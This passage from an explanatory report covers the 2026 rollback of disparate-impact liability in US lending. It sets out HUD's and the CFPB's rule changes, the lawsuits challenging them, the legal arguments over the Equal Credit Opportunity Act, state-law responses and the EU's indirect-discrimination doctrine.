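In 2013, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued its own rule on how to prove these claims. It replaced the rule in 2020, but a court blocked the new version before it took effect, and HUD restored the original in 2023. On 14 January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete the rule and leave the matter to the courts. The deletion was still a proposal in August, when HUD (2026) reopened the comment period for 60 days and proposed similar deletions from its rules for organisations that receive federal housing money. Deleting the rule would not overturn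 the Supreme Court's decision.

The position therefore depends on the type of loan:

| Type of loan | Intentional discrimination, including through a proxy | Neutral practice with an unjustified racial effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage or other loan on a home | Unlawful under both acts | Claims possible under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws |
| Car loan, credit card, personal or business loan | Unlawful under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No claim under Regulation B; claims possible under some state laws, or if a court rejects the CFPB's reading of the act |

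### The lawsuits and the arguments

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), the non-profit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB over its revised ECOA rule in federal court in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026 (NFHA, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). BLDS provides statistical analysis to clients including banks, and SolasAI develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, and the final written arguments are due on 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

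The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations filed a second suit, in federal court in Massachusetts, on 29 October. The National Consumer Law Center, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

The central dispute is whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race covers the effects of an action. The CFPB concludes that it does not, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court relied partly on broader wording in the Fair Housing Act, which also makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase. According to Consumer Finance Monitor,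 the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB for this reason.

Opponents of the rule rely on history and purpose. NCLC cites congressional reports from the 1970s stating that Congress meant the effects test from *Griggs*, the case about the high-school diploma, to apply to credit. Eight federal agencies endorsed that view in 1994, and Congress has amended the act several times without rejecting it. NCLC also argues that the Supreme Court interpreted the same language in *Griggs*, but the employment provision in that case also covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, which weakens the comparison. The legislative history is the better argument, but its strength depends on how much the judges consider anything outside the text.

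HUD also argues that liability for unintended disparities pushes organisations to consider race and to balance their results by race, which the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids in most circumstances. It cites the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard. The risk is real if a lender responds to a lawsuit by setting a different cut-off for each race. It is much smaller if the remedy is to add applicants' debt to a model that used only their district, because the lender applies the same rule to every applicant and uses race only to measure the outcome.

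The disparate impact doctrine required staff, testing and paperwork from the lenders that Black and colleagues describe, but it seldom forced them to accept a worse model. Some were comfortable defending a disparity with projected losses of profit, and others rejected any alternative that was even slightly less accurate. The interviews give little support to the claim in President Trump's executive order of April 2025 that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination". The order told agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules.

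The plaintiffs in Washington also object to how the CFPB made the rule. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), they say the agency ignored what companies had spent to comply with the old rule. They add that lenders will now need separate procedures for mortgages and other loans. NCLC reports further complaints about a comment period of only 32 days and the authority of the agency's acting director.

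Neither the old nor the new Regulation B settles what the statute means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes themselves and need not defer to an agency's reading. HUD cites this decision to argue that its own rule is unnecessary. A borrower can also cite it when asking a court to reject the CFPB's interpretation. A lender that stops testing its car-loan model therefore takes the risk that a court will reject that interpretation.

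The change may have its largest effect through examinations, which motivated lenders more than lawsuits did. The CFPB had already announced in a memo, before it amended Regulation B, that it would stop examining lenders for bias based on statistical evidence alone.

### State law and the European Union

State law can fill part of the gap. NCLC reports that every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, and singles out those of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as strong. Not all of these laws cover unintended effects. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may break state law. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted a disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and Maryland strengthened its housing law on discriminatory effects in May 2026. NFHA (2026) announced that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance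 on 17 September 2026 saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in lending, housing and other fields.

The European Union's equivalent of disparate impact is *indirect discrimination*. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The directive applies to goods and services offered to the public. The EU's Court of Justice considered something close to redlining in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district and less than two metres above the ground elsewhere. The court held that the directive also protected a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma. *Discrimination, artificial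 intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* describes a gap in laws of this kind, which mostly apply only to characteristics such as skin colour. A model could sort people into new categories that do not correlate with any of these characteristics, and unfair treatment based on those categories could be legal.
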